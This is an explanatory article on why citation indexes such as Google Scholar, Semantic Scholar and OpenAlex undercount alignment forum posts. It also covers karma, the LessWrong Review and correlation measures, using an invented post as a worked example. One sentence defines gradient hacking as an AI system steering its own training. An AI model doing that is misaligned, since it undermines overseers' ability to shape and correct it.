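# Counting the influence of alignment writing published on forums: citation indexes, karma and the LessWrong Review

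## Forum posts and how a citation is counted

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of the field's writing first appears as posts on public forums and personal blogs. The best-known forums are LessWrong, which has broad interests, and the Alignment Forum. The same team runs both, but the Alignment Forum is smaller and is for technical alignment research. It is harder to tell which posts mattered than which journal articles did. The standard measure of a scholarly work's influence is its citation count, the number of later works that list it among their references. Citation indexes, the databases that produce these counts, were developed around papers and books.

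Researchers do rely on citation counts. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of the philosophical assumptions in 94 alignment papers, started from four "seed papers", which the researchers chose using their own judgment and Google Scholar counts above 1,000. An equally influential forum post with a count of zero could have been chosen on judgment alone.

### What a post is, and who can publish one

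A post can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a small book, and it appears under its author's username with a vote score and comments. LessWrong grew out of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of that blog's two main writers, founded LessWrong in March 2009 as a community blog about human rationality. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, activity on LessWrong had shrunk to a fraction of its peak by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. AI was a subject from the start, because Yudkowsky had also co-founded an AI safety institute and many early readers came for both rationality and AI.

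Anyone with a username, an email address and a password can open a LessWrong account, and the site welcomes posts on practically any topic. Moderators read every new user's first post before it goes live, and the site displays rejected ones on a public page, without the username, so that people can check the decisions. First-time writers may not submit any AI-generated text, and a later update to the rules requires established users to put AI-written passages in a marked block. Moderators judge whether a post suits the site, but no expert has to check it. The moderators are also busy. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind both forums, reported that the amount of new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the AI rules.

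The Alignment Forum is much harder to join. It opened in beta in July 2018 and officially that October, as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 FAQ, says that only some 50 to 100 members could post there without review, and that working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. In reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator said the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people. Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum, and non-members can submit their own posts for review. The AI Alignment Forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success* notice says that a decision will be made within three days, during which the post is already public on LessWrong.

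The two forums share a database, and whatever appears on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. This matters for counting because a single text then has two web addresses. It often has a third, because research groups such as Redwood Research and METR keep their own blogs, as do individual researchers, and many of them copy their posts to the forums. Only the owner of a blog decides what to publish there.

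A preprint is closer to a journal article than a forum post is. Its author uploads a finished paper to a repository such as arXiv, which screens submissions lightly but does not referee them. The repository gives the paper a permanent number, keeps every version, and publishes the title, authors and date in a form that software can read. For a refereed paper, an editor sends the manuscript to experts and publishes it only if their reports are good enough. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting manuscripts in 2026, requires authors to already have a preprint in a repository. Its editors and reviewers then judge whether the claims are correct, whether they add insight, and whether at least some alignment researchers should read the paper before anything else. The published paper is a permanent version of record that the author cannot quietly revise, whereas a forum author can edit a post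 years later.

The founders of the Alignment Forum thought that readers' ratings could serve the same purpose as peer review, but faster. The organizers of the Alignment Journal describe forum feedback as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular posts. They have an interest in saying so because they are promoting a journal. Still, no expert is obliged to read a given forum post, while the journal tentatively plans to pay its reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper.

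Refereeing matters less for citation counts than one might expect. One of the four seed papers with more than 1,000 citations, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, appears as a plain arXiv preprint in the reference list of *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field. To be counted, a work needs an identifier and tidy descriptive data. The usual identifier is a DOI, a permanent code that an agency such as Crossref registers, and a forum post ordinarily has none.

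### Three steps behind every count

A citation count is the output of a three-step process, and an index must complete every step before it adds a citation to a work's total.

1. The index must hold a record of the cited work, an entry with at least a title and usually authors, a date and an identifier. A work without a record has nowhere to receive a citation.
2. Software must extract the reference list from the citing paper and cut it into separate references.
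3. The index must then join each reference to the record it refers to. This is reference matching.

According to Crossref's *Matchmaker, matchmaker, make me a match*, matching makes citation counts possible, along with the h-indexes and journal impact factors computed from them. Matching is trivial when a reference already carries a DOI, but Crossref explains that the database often has only a line of text or a few separate fields. Among references that publishers had let Crossref share, 43% had neither a DOI from the publisher nor a full line of text, according to a count from before mid-2022 in Crossref's *What if I told you that bibliographic references can be structured*. Software had to match these using the separate fields.

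Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* describes a test of two methods for matching references to the works they cite, using 2,000 plain-text references. The older method split each reference into fields such as author, title and year, then looked those up. It found 86.85% of the true links. The newer method, which uses the whole reference as a search query and then checks the result, found 94.56%. The links they made were almost always right (98.95% for the older method and 98.09% for the newer), so the typical error is a missed citation rather than a false one. The newer method went wrong mainly where the record was incomplete or mistaken, or where the reference contained stray text.

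These references came from Crossref's collection, and the score covers only links to works that Crossref has on file. References to forum posts are presumably much harder to link. Inera's *Why does this reference link not link to Crossref*, a help page for software that adds DOIs to reference lists, lists the same conditions for users: the software must be able to read the reference, Crossref must have the work, and the record must contain enough data to compare.

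To see what happens when a step fails, suppose a user called tamsin_q publishes "Lazy Oracles" on LessWrong in March 2021, and ten papers later cite it.

Suppose the index has no record of the post. Even if its software correctly finds "Lazy Oracles" in all ten reference lists, there is no entry to credit, so none of the ten citations is counted and the post has no page where a count could appear.

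A forum post can have a record in a citation index and still show zero citations, even if ten papers cite it. This happens when the papers cite the post in a footnote, or by a long web address that breaks across two lines, and the software extracting the references discards the fragments.

Even if both of those steps work, the count can still be zero because the details don't match. The record has the username, the year 2021 and the LessWrong address. The ten references have the author's real name, Tamsin Quill, the year 2022 (when she revised the post) and the Alignment Forum address. A strict matching program would not link them to the record.

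If a post has no record in a citation index, the missing page is at least noticeable, though anyone tallying citations is likely to record a zero. If the post has a record with zero citations, a reader can't tell whether no one cited it or the index failed to extract or match the references. Partial failure may be worse, because the count looks informative. If the index captures only three of the ten references to "Lazy Oracles", it shows three citations and the post looks like a minor success.

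References to forum posts point to forum addresses. In the reference list of the survey *AI Alignment*, the entry for a post about problems with AI debate has an Alignment Forum address, while the entry for *Concrete problems in AI safety* has an arXiv number.

### Four things that "influence" can mean

People who call a post influential may mean that many people read it, that readers thought well of it, that other forum writers built on it, or that academic papers acknowledge it. A post can easily have one of these kinds of influence without the others, and no single measure covers all four.

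Traffic figures measure attention. Lightcone Infrastructure reported almost twice as many LessWrong users in 2025 as in 2024, and about 65% more sessions and page views, but these totals cover the whole site and don't show how much attention any one post received. Attention also depends partly on the moderators, who choose about three posts a week to email to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. More than half of the subscribers typically open the email.

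Karma and the LessWrong Review both measure approval. Karma is the weighted sum of readers' votes on a post, with votes from users who have more karma counting for more. The Review is a yearly process in which users nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old. The site asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, so an upvote doesn't mean that the voter checked the argument or ever used it. Karma also partly measures attention, since a post that few people open can't collect many votes.

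Links from one post to another, called pingbacks, record how other forum writers use a post. They resemble citations more than karma does, because someone had to write something and choose to link to the earlier post. But not every link reflects intellectual influence. More than half of the incoming links shown beneath the LessWrong FAQ come from the site's monthly welcome threads.

Citation counts are meant to measure acknowledged use in academic papers. Three free indexes, Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, provide evidence of this use. Searching reference lists for forum addresses also provides evidence, without needing an index to have a record of the post or match citations to it. Publishing a paper version of a post, with substantially the same content, changes what the indexes can detect. Papers do cite forum posts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026)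 cites at least five from the two forums, in the same reference list as a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. One of the posts is a shortform entry, which is similar to a jotted note. Another is a 2019 post labelled in the list as the "canonical coinage" of the term gradient hacking, which refers to an AI system steering its own training.

Citations capture only acknowledged influence. A researcher can absorb an idea from a forum and never cite it, and company executives and ministers have no reference lists. Lightcone Infrastructure cares most about this unacknowledged influence, and claims that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Its evidence is mostly testimony. It quotes Matt Clifford, chair of the British research agency ARIA, who was struck by how similar the AI risks people in China wanted to discuss were to those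 in a LessWrong post. Clifford added that he didn't know how much of the resemblance was causal, and none of the measures described above could determine that.

### Reading a correlation coefficient

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities, such as karma and citations, move together across a set of cases. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the quantities rise in perfect step, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and near 0 there is no consistent tendency of the kind the coefficient measures.

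Pearson's coefficient, r, works on the values themselves. For each post, take how far its karma x lies from the average karma x̄ and how far its citations y lie from the average ȳ. Multiply the two distances, add up the products, and scale the result so that it can't leave the range from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Posts that are above average on both counts, or below average on both, raise r. The calculation multiplies each post's distances from the two averages, so posts far from the averages affect r much more than posts near them.

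Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks. The post with the least karma gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. Citation counts are ranked the same way. The top post gets the same rank whether it leads by one vote or by a thousand.

Karma and citation counts both have many small values and a few huge ones, so the choice between Pearson's r and Spearman's coefficient can change the answer completely. For example, five invented posts have karma of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 400, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 60 citations respectively. Pearson's r is 0.99, which looks like a near-perfect relationship, but Spearman's coefficient is 0. Without the most famous post, both coefficients are −1, because citations fall as karma rises among the other four. Five posts are too few to support any conclusion, but one extreme post can distort a much larger sample in the same way.

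Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If r between karma and citations were 0.5, r² would be 0.25, so a prediction from karma would leave 75% of the variation in citations unexplained. An r of 0.3 would leave 91% unexplained. Even a high r wouldn't show that one causes the other. Karma might bring a post to the notice of people who write papers, or good posts might attract votes and citations separately.

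False zeros can also distort the correlation between karma and citations. If an index misses citations to posts at random, the measured correlation will usually be weaker than the real one. If popular posts are more likely to have a record in the index, it may be stronger, because karma would then partly predict whether the index can count a post's citations.

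## Google Scholar: which posts it lists and which it misses

Google Scholar is a free search engine for academic writing that shows how many other works cite each result. Delgado López-Cózar, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2017) describe these counts as a byproduct in *Google Scholar*, a book chapter on how the service works. The two Google engineers who conceived the service wanted to help people find papers and needed citations to rank the results.

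Scholar doesn't publish a list of the sources it covers. Its crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, look for documents that seem academic, and software turns each one into a record without human checking. A forum post can be listed if a crawler reads its page, or if Scholar builds a record of it from the reference lists of papers that cite it.

### What the crawler needs from a page

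Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* appears to exclude forums, because it requires a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles. Google counts journal and conference papers, technical reports, dissertations, preprints, drafts and abstracts as scholarly, but not news, book reviews or editorials. LessWrong plainly fails this test. The Alignment Forum comes closer, but it also carries short notes and commentary. Google says it can't make exceptions to any of its guidelines.

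In practice, Scholar's software is less strict than the rule. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues point out that it takes in any type of document an author manages to deposit in a repository, because nobody checks by hand. Forum posts have turned up in it too. The rule is therefore a poor guide to what the software keeps out, though it gives a forum no grounds for complaint when its posts are missing.

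"Lazy Oracles", the invented post by tamsin_q (Tamsin Quill), meets some of Google Scholar's technical rules. Google wants readers to see the full text, or at least the author's complete abstract, without logging in or closing a pop-up, and anyone can read a LessWrong post. Google also wants each article to have its own address. "Lazy Oracles" has one, or two if it also appears on the Alignment Forum.

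Google Scholar needs every article's title, author and date. A site can supply them in meta tags, which are hidden fields that software can read. These tags are usually called citation_title, citation_author and citation_publication_date. If any of the three is missing, Scholar processes the page as if it had no meta tags.

The forum has the title of "Lazy Oracles" but only a username for its author, and Google Scholar's guidelines call for the full name of at least the first author. The author tag might well pass anyway, because a program probably can't distinguish "tamsin_q" from a name. But Google's guiding principle is that a page should describe an article the way other papers would cite it, and other papers may cite this one under the name Tamsin Quill.

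Google Scholar can still list a page with no usable meta tags, based on its layout. The software takes the largest text at the top of the page as the title. The author's name should be directly above or below it, in type smaller than the title but larger than the body text. An unpublished work should also show the date of its present version on a separate line. For "Lazy Oracles" that date would be 2022, when it was revised, whereas the meta tag should give the publication date, 2021.

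Forum pages fit these conventions badly. They tend to show the username in small type near a vote score and use larger type for section headings further down, so the software could easily pick the wrong text or find no author. Google warns that it can't parse such pages with full accuracy, and that misreading a field can keep a document out of Scholar.

A misread title also causes problems for posts that Scholar does list. If Scholar lists "Lazy Oracles" under the website's name, papers that cite the post by its correct title will fail to match the record. Scholar also often treats documents with the same title as duplicates, so if it made this mistake on hundreds of posts, most of them might disappear.

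Google also requires an article to list the works it cites under a heading such as "References", as numbered formal citations without commentary. Forum writers mostly link to earlier posts mid-sentence, so Scholar will probably find no references in those posts, even the ones it lists. If fifty other posts build on "Lazy Oracles" and no paper does, its citation count is likely to be zero.

An individual author can avoid most of these problems. Google advises putting the work on a personal website as a PDF, with a large title, the authors' names below it and a bibliography at the end, and linking to the file from a page of publications. The crawler should then find it within several weeks. Tamsin Quill could do this in an afternoon without help from LessWrong. Posting the piece to arXiv would also get it into Scholar.

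### Records built from other people's references

Google Scholar can list a post that its crawler has never read. When Scholar can't match a paper's reference to an existing record, it creates a new one from the reference, as Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues explain. These records are labelled [CITATION] in search results. Some come from library catalogues, but those for forum posts nearly always come from papers' references.

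Google Scholar can list a forum post if the post is cited in a paper that Scholar can read. The post doesn't need meta tags, a particular layout or a place on a scholarly website.

The record's accuracy depends on the reference it came from. Suppose ten papers cite "Lazy Oracles". Six name Tamsin Quill as the author and give the plain title, three name tamsin_q and add "LessWrong" to the title, and one gives only the Alignment Forum address. If Scholar doesn't match these references to the same work, it will hold three records with counts of six, three and one. Someone who takes the count from the top result will then count six citations instead of ten.

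References to posts vary like this because no standard form exists. In *how to cite lesswrong as an academic source*, someone writing a dissertation on AI and law asked how to justify citing LessWrong. One reply compared posts to several kinds of source, from news reports to papers without peer review, depending on the author. Another participant had cited the site as a blog because the reference manager Zotero has an option for that. The dissertation might not add to any citation count, because Scholar leaves out the full text of files over five megabytes, including their reference lists, and long dissertations often exceed that size.

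Preprints and conference papers often collect citations before a journal publishes the final article, so Google Scholar tries to group the versions and pool their citations, according to its *Publisher Support* page. Identical copies of a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum should be easy to group, but grouping tends to fail when the metadata is poor, and each version then collects citations separately. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues consider it essential to group the versions by hand before any citation analysis.

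Citation-only records also bias any sample of posts drawn from Scholar. Such a record exists because somebody cited the work, so its count starts at one or more. Similarly, Scholar holds practically no patents with zero citations, and seems to include patents largely because other documents cite them. An average over all the forum posts in Scholar would be too high because it would leave out most uncited posts.

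### Attempts to get forum writing listed

The best-documented case of forum posts in Scholar comes from the EA Forum. In *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, Slattery (2022) reported coming across such posts that November while looking for behavioural science research for a newsletter. Scholar listed them under the wrong titles and, for no obvious reason, ranked one first for "effective altruism".

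The people who replied gave different explanations. alexherwix, who had cited EA Forum posts in academic articles, thought Google was finding those citations. DAOMaxi, who works in search engine optimization, thought Google's software had classified some posts as scholarly and then guessed their titles because the pages had no academic meta tags. The wrong titles support DAOMaxi's explanation, since a record built from a reference would normally have the title that the citing author typed. Both could be right about different posts. DAOMaxi also believed Google counts ordinary web links to an article as citations, but Google's guidelines describe only formal references.

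The listings may have been older than they seemed. Erich Grunewald replied to Slattery that Alignment Forum posts had been visible in Scholar for some time. Another commenter, Alexander Saeri, got similar results by searching for "alignment forum" but saw none for "less wrong". LessWrong posts may still have been listed, because "less wrong" is a common phrase and searching for it doesn't search by website.

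JP Addison, who could change the EA Forum's software, had already prepared code to add the tags. Addison worried that Google might take them for spam, because most of the forum's content isn't academic, and that many users don't write under their real names. DAOMaxi advised adding the tags to every post and letting Google ignore what it didn't want. Asked for evidence, DAOMaxi could cite only ten years of professional experience, and put the chance of being right above 90%. The advice is hard to reconcile with Google's rule that a site should consist primarily of scholarly articles. The exchange stopped on 14 November 2022, and Addison had not said that the change was live.

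Google Scholar usually takes six to nine months to update an existing record, and may take several years for very large sites. Even if the EA Forum had added tags that week, Google Scholar could still have shown the wrong titles the following summer.

The essayist Gwern Branwen got a personal website, gwern.net, into Scholar with meta tags. Branwen copied the approach from the sites of the scientist Michael Nielsen, which Scholar already listed, and ended up with ten tags without knowing which of them mattered. The ten include the three fields Google requires. Several others control how a link looks on social media and probably had no effect on the listing. "Gwern Branwen" is a pen name, so Scholar can list pseudonymous work, at least when the pseudonym looks like a name. Still, one person's collection of long, heavily referenced essays is much closer to what Google asks for than a forum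 open to anyone. Branwen also has to keep merging entries by hand where Scholar has listed citations of one work as citations of several.

Branwen described all this on LessWrong, in reply to a request that Leon Lang posted on 8 January 2023. Lang wanted the site to make its posts easy to cite, as the mathematics site MathOverflow does with ready-made references. The AI researcher Neel Nanda thought it would be easy to generate references in BibTeX, the format many scientists use for their bibliographies, but hard to get Scholar to crawl the posts and include them in its network of citations. He thought the references would be much less useful without that. Branwen replied that a small set of meta tags would be enough to get the posts into Scholar, and that crawling shouldn't be a problem because Scholar seems to rely on Google's ordinary crawler. Google's guidelines support this, since in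 them Google asks websites to admit Googlebot, its ordinary search crawler.

Nanda may have underrated the easy task of giving every LessWrong post a reference to copy. Papers citing a post would then use the same title, author and address. Their references would be far more likely to match, and Scholar would collect the citations in one citation-only record even if it never crawled the page.

The request came up again in a later LessWrong discussion, where a user argued that policy reports rarely cite research on the two forums partly because there is no citation tool, though the same user thought most AI posts weren't fit to cite in such reports anyway. Someone who evidently had the authority to approve changes offered to review and accept the feature if anybody wrote the code. Participants again noted that usernames look awkward in a reference's author list. One suggested telling authors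 that they were more likely to be cited if they used their real names.

Participants in that discussion treated the Scholar tags as something LessWrong had yet to add. It is unconfirmed whether LessWrong or the EA Forum has them now. According to a LessWrong developer's comment on *how forummagnum builds communities of inquiry*, the two sites have shared one codebase since 2021 but keep separate branches, so a feature can exist on one and not the other. Anyone can check a post by viewing the page source in a browser and searching for "citation_title".

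Forum software generally wasn't designed to work with Google Scholar. In *How to add Google Scholar citation meta tags to posts*, the operator of an academic journal that runs on Discourse, a popular forum program, asked how to add the tags and learned that it would take a custom plugin. Tags don't guarantee a listing either. The Public Knowledge Project makes Open Journal Systems, journal software that Google recommends. Its staff explain in *Google Scholar is not picking up articles* that their plugin only adds the tags, and the project doesn't control what Scholar does with them.

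### Estimating how many posts Scholar lists

The only figure for the EA Forum in Slattery's thread comes from DAOMaxi, who found about 48 posts in Scholar in November 2022. DAOMaxi searched for "site:" followed by the forum's address, which restricts the results to that website. The same search works for LessWrong and is the obvious way to measure coverage.

Google Scholar warns against using "site:" searches to count the works it lists from a website, for two reasons. The search covers only the primary version of each work, so it may leave out works for which the website hosts another version. The number of results is also usually an estimate from a small fraction of the index, because Google meant it to help people narrow a search. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues, who used these searches to measure the size of universities and publishers, add that repeating a search can give a very different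 number, even a lower one, because Scholar drops pages that vanish from the web.

The restriction to primary versions is a particular problem for alignment writing because much of it exists in several copies. When Google Scholar can process a publisher's full text of a work, it makes that the primary version. A post that later became a journal article could therefore drop out of a "site:lesswrong.com" search while remaining in Scholar. A LessWrong post would also drop out if Scholar took its Alignment Forum copy as primary. The search probably misses citation-only records too, since they don't come from a page on the forum. DAOMaxi's count of 48 shows that Scholar listed some EA Forum posts, but not what share of the forum they made up.

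To detect broken indexing, Google recommends searching by title for several dozen articles from a site. The same check could estimate the share of LessWrong posts that Scholar lists, but the posts would have to be chosen at random, because famous posts are more likely to have a record. It would also help to note whether each result is a page that Scholar crawled or a citation-only record, and whether the title is right. A sample of several dozen posts gives only a rough percentage. If 10 out of 40 turned up, the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 40%. That range is still more informative than 48 out of an unknown total.

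### What a threshold of 1,000 citations does

Researchers use Scholar's counts to decide what to read, and gaps in the counts can carry over into their conclusions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a study of values in alignment research, used the counts twice. The researchers picked four seed papers with more than 1,000 citations each, then used Semantic Scholar to find 576 papers citing the seeds and sorted these by Google Scholar count. They called the count "a weak proxy" for quality and impact. They kept 94 papers after discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

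A forum-only post would be at a disadvantage at both points. To pass 1,000, it would need that many citations in a single record. If Scholar split a post's 1,200 citations into records of 700, 350 and 150, the post would fail. In the sorted list, a post with a missing or divided count would fall toward the bottom. Sorting alone doesn't exclude anything, but the researchers also limited their sample for lack of time, partly because looking up Scholar counts took so long.

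Very few papers reach the threshold of 1,000 citations, and perhaps no forum-only post would reach it even if Scholar counted perfectly. The researchers also don't claim that their sample is complete. But a post may miss the threshold because of a username or a misread heading, whereas a paper that misses it has at least had its citations counted.

The four highly cited seed papers shaped what the study could find, because all of them deal with training AI systems on human preferences or instructions. Among the 94 papers that the researchers reached through them, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never defined or described values. Writers who discuss human values only on forums might define them more carefully or less so, but a sample that starts from Scholar counts is unlikely to include enough of their work to tell.

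## Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex: what happens to a reference to a post

Google Scholar has no service for downloading its data, so researchers who want to analyse thousands of papers often turn to Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex. Both are free, let anyone download citation links in bulk, and are much more open about their methods than Google is. The main difference for forum posts is that Google Scholar creates a citation-only record when a paper cites a work missing from its index, while neither Semantic Scholar nor OpenAlex describes doing anything similar.

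### How a work gets into Semantic Scholar

Semantic Scholar, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI launched in 2015, indexes over 200 million papers from publishers, data providers and web crawls, according to *About Semantic Scholar*. Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023) count more than 50 sources, including Crossref and arXiv, in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*. A source typically supplies a title, authors, a venue and a date, often with a link to a PDF.

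LessWrong isn't an academic publisher and its posts ordinarily have no DOI, so a post would probably have to enter Semantic Scholar through its web crawler, which collects academic PDFs. In July 2023, Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions* ruled out non-academic papers and anything without a public PDF. They also said that the automated system might filter out PDFs that weren't formatted as academic papers, and that the crawler could have trouble with websites built in JavaScript. LessWrong posts have no PDF, and the site relies heavily on JavaScript.

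Tamsin Quill could make a PDF of "Lazy Oracles" and put it on her own website, which is enough for Google Scholar if the PDF is suitably formatted. Semantic Scholar was stricter in 2023. It advised authors to publish through an approved source or in a peer-reviewed journal listed in the Directory of Open Access Journals. Authors who had claimed their author page could submit a link to a PDF and wait about two weeks, with no guarantee that the paper would be added. Semantic Scholar creates those pages automatically from the publications it finds, so someone who had written only forum posts would have no page to claim, though they could still submit a link.

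The same filter also removes forum posts that cite papers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* used Semantic Scholar to find works that cited its seed papers, so it was very unlikely to find a forum post that discussed them, however carefully.

### From a PDF to a citation link

Semantic Scholar extracts many of its citations from PDFs. A PDF mostly consists of instructions for placing characters on a page, so the software must infer where words begin and end and what order they come in. It then makes an image of each page and identifies regions such as paragraphs and tables. It labels the text by type, such as title, author, body or bibliography, and splits each bibliography entry into its parts. Kinney and colleagues acknowledge that the process is difficult and error-prone.

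Ammar, Groeneveld and colleagues (2018), in *Construction of the Literature Graph in Semantic Scholar*, tested an earlier version of the software on about 54,000 documents from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, counting only exact matches as correct. It scored 98.0 out of 100 for the years in references and 97.0 for the authors, but only 89.3 for the titles, which matter most for finding the cited work. These figures are old and come from medicine, where reference lists are fairly uniform, so they are weak evidence of how well today's software handles a reference to a forum post.

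One of the errors they describe could easily affect posts. The software dropped "Clinical review:" from the start of a paper's title, probably because it had learned from many examples to ignore whatever came before a colon. Forum writers often start a post's title with the name of a series, followed by a colon.

The 2018 software extracted the title, authors, venue and year from each reference. It had no field for a web address. This hardly matters for a journal article, but the address is often the most distinctive part of a reference to a post.

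The next step is to link the reference to a record. Kinney and colleagues used approximate text matching on title and authors, and hoped to eventually replace it with the model they had trained to spot duplicate papers. That model groups papers with similar titles, then scores how closely each pair's titles, abstracts, authors and venues match.

Approximate matching would solve some of the problems with "Lazy Oracles". It doesn't compare addresses or years, so it wouldn't matter that the papers cite the Alignment Forum address while the record has the LessWrong one, or that they give the year as 2022 instead of 2021. The author's name could still matter, since "tamsin_q" and "Tamsin Quill" are only partly alike. But Semantic Scholar probably doesn't have a record of the post to match against.

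It is less clear what users see when Semantic Scholar can't link a reference. The specification for its data service, which alexandreteles copied in *Semantic Scholar API (Academic Graph)*, defines a paper's reference count as the total number of papers it references and its citation count as the number of citations Semantic Scholar has found. This suggests that an unlinked reference adds nothing to the cited work's citation count, but the reference count could include every entry in the printed list or only the linked ones. Semantic Scholar's downloadable citation file consists of links between papers, so it presumably omits unlinked references.

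The reference may still appear in the full text of open-access papers, which Semantic Scholar also distributes, with their bibliographies marked up. Someone could search those bibliographies for a post's title whether or not the post has a record. In January 2023 that collection had about 810,000 computer science papers, compared with 9.7 million computer science records in the whole index, so a search would have covered roughly 8% of the field's papers. It would probably have covered a larger share of alignment papers, because so many of them are on arXiv.

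Semantic Scholar also tries to judge how much a citation matters, but it can't do this for posts because they have no record. It sorts citations into background, method and comparison of results, and marks some as "highly influential". A citation can get this label if the two papers share no author and the citing paper either mentions the work at least three times in sentences that cite nothing else, or uses a phrase such as "build upon" or "inspired by". These rules are crude, but they are meant to distinguish a paper that develops an idea from one that mentions it in passing. That distinction would be useful for forum posts, some of which papers cite only as the origin of a term.

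### OpenAlex and the references it drops

In May 2021 Microsoft announced that it would close Microsoft Academic Graph, a free database of papers and the citations between them. The nonprofit OurResearch launched OpenAlex as a replacement in January 2022 (Priem, Piwowar and Orr, *OpenAlex*, 2022), starting from Microsoft's data. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists the current sources, which include Crossref, DataCite, PubMed, arXiv, thousands of institutional repositories and more than 50 million open-access PDFs. OpenAlex compares each incoming record with the works it already has. If the record matches one, OpenAlex combines them. If not, the record may become a new work.

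OpenAlex includes many documents that aren't conventional scholarship. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found more than 1.7 million library guides in OpenAlex, which are web pages where librarians recommend resources. They also found that the most cited work for which OpenAlex lists no references was the manual for the statistical programming language R, which isn't a journal article or a conventional book. An informal document can evidently collect many citations once it has a record. It doesn't necessarily need a DOI, since only about half the works in OpenAlex had one in 2022.

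Forum posts are mostly missing from OpenAlex because nobody supplies it with records of them. Library guides have somehow reached the database, though they are no more scholarly than the average Alignment Forum post. An older post might, by luck, have a record left over from Microsoft's data.

A reference to a post in someone else's paper won't create an OpenAlex record for the post. OpenAlex's *Citations* explains that OpenAlex takes a paper's reference list from whichever source supplied the paper's record, and can also read it from the PDF if the paper is open access. It then looks for each cited work by DOI, which is highly reliable, or by other details if the reference has no DOI, which is less reliable. When it finds a match, it adds the cited work to the paper's list and a citation to the cited work's count. If OpenAlex doesn't have the cited work, it discards the reference, since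 "references to unknown works are dropped".

Borrego and Urbano describe an ordinary article with nine references in its printed list, of which OpenAlex shows only five. The missing ones are three documents from the US Department of Education and a monograph. OpenAlex had a record of the monograph but failed to match the reference to it. Government reports resemble forum posts in that both are often web documents without a DOI, and the researchers who cite them know exactly which document they mean.

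Web of Science and Scopus, the main subscription databases, handle references to works they don't index differently. According to Borrego and Urbano, they keep these references as secondary entries, so the citation is recorded even though a normal search won't find the cited document. In principle, a researcher with a subscription could use these entries to count references to a post. But the count would cover a smaller literature, since Kinney and colleagues put each database at about 84 million articles in 2023, compared with 205 million for OpenAlex. It would also probably miss many of the preprints in which alignment researchers cite posts.

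OpenAlex is missing many references even from conventional publications. Borrego and Urbano report that Culbert and colleagues compared 16.8 million recent publications covered by OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, about a fifth fewer than Web of Science (725 million) or Scopus (727 million). In November 2025, 64% of the works in OpenAlex's standard collection had no references recorded. Some of those works really have none, but others, such as the R manual, have references that OpenAlex lacks. If a paper's whole reference list is missing, any citation of a post is missing too.

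OpenAlex's rule is defensible. References contain typing errors and half-remembered titles, and a database that created a new work for every unmatched reference would fill up with duplicates, as Google Scholar has to some extent. But under this rule an alignment paper may lose its references to much of the work it builds on, while a physicist who cites only journal articles loses just an occasional one.

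### What the Walden rebuild changed

OpenAlex replaced its software in November 2025 with a rebuild called Walden. The change affects forum writing mainly through repositories, where authors can deposit papers, theses, reports and much else. According to OpenAlex's *Repositories*, a deposit becomes another location for a work that OpenAlex already has, or a new work if it matches nothing.

When Walden started, OpenAlex added a huge backlog of unmatched deposits and put them in a separate expansion corpus because their descriptions were often poor. Searches through the data service leave this corpus out unless the user asks for it. Later unmatched deposits go straight into the core, which users search by default.

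Borrego and Urbano counted 271.3 million works in OpenAlex's core as of November 2025, and another 192 million in the expansion corpus. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared copies of the database from September 2025 and February 2026, with the expansion corpus included. Among records dated 2018 to 2024, the number from repositories rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, while the number from journals grew by just over 1%.

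Suppose Tamsin Quill deposited "Lazy Oracles" in a university repository in 2024 and it matched no published work. It would now be in the expansion corpus. If she had waited until 2026, it would be in the core. A default search would find the 2026 deposit but not the 2024 one, so a searcher might easily conclude that the earlier deposit had never been indexed. Anyone looking for deposited posts should add "corpus=all" to the query to include the expansion corpus.

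OpenAlex checks about 5,000 repositories for changed records every day, whatever their size. The record of a deposit has to be easy for the software to read. It should give the title, at least the first author's name, and the address of a PDF or web page that the software can reach without logging in.

Once the deposit has a record, citations in papers that give only the forum address might start to count. OpenAlex can match a reference by details other than a DOI, and the title and author would be the same wherever the text appeared. This is an inference from the rules, and OpenAlex warns that such matching is less reliable.

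A later journal article could split the citation count. Some repositories register their own DOI for each deposit. If the record has no other DOI, OpenAlex treats the deposit and the published article as separate works, each with its own citations. Quill could prevent this by adding the publisher's DOI to the repository record.

Most works in OpenAlex also have a score that adjusts for age and field, which would make it fairer to compare a deposited post with papers. The score divides the citations a work received, in its year of publication and the following three years, by the average for works of the same year, type and subfield:

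score = citations received / citations expected

If "Lazy Oracles" had 6 citations in that period and comparable works averaged 1.5, it would score 4, or four times the expected number. But the formula can't correct for citations that OpenAlex fails to match. If OpenAlex missed half of the six because they pointed to the forum version, the post would have 3 citations and a score of 2. The average for comparable works would fall too if they lost citations at the same rate, but works that researchers normally cite by DOI probably lose fewer.

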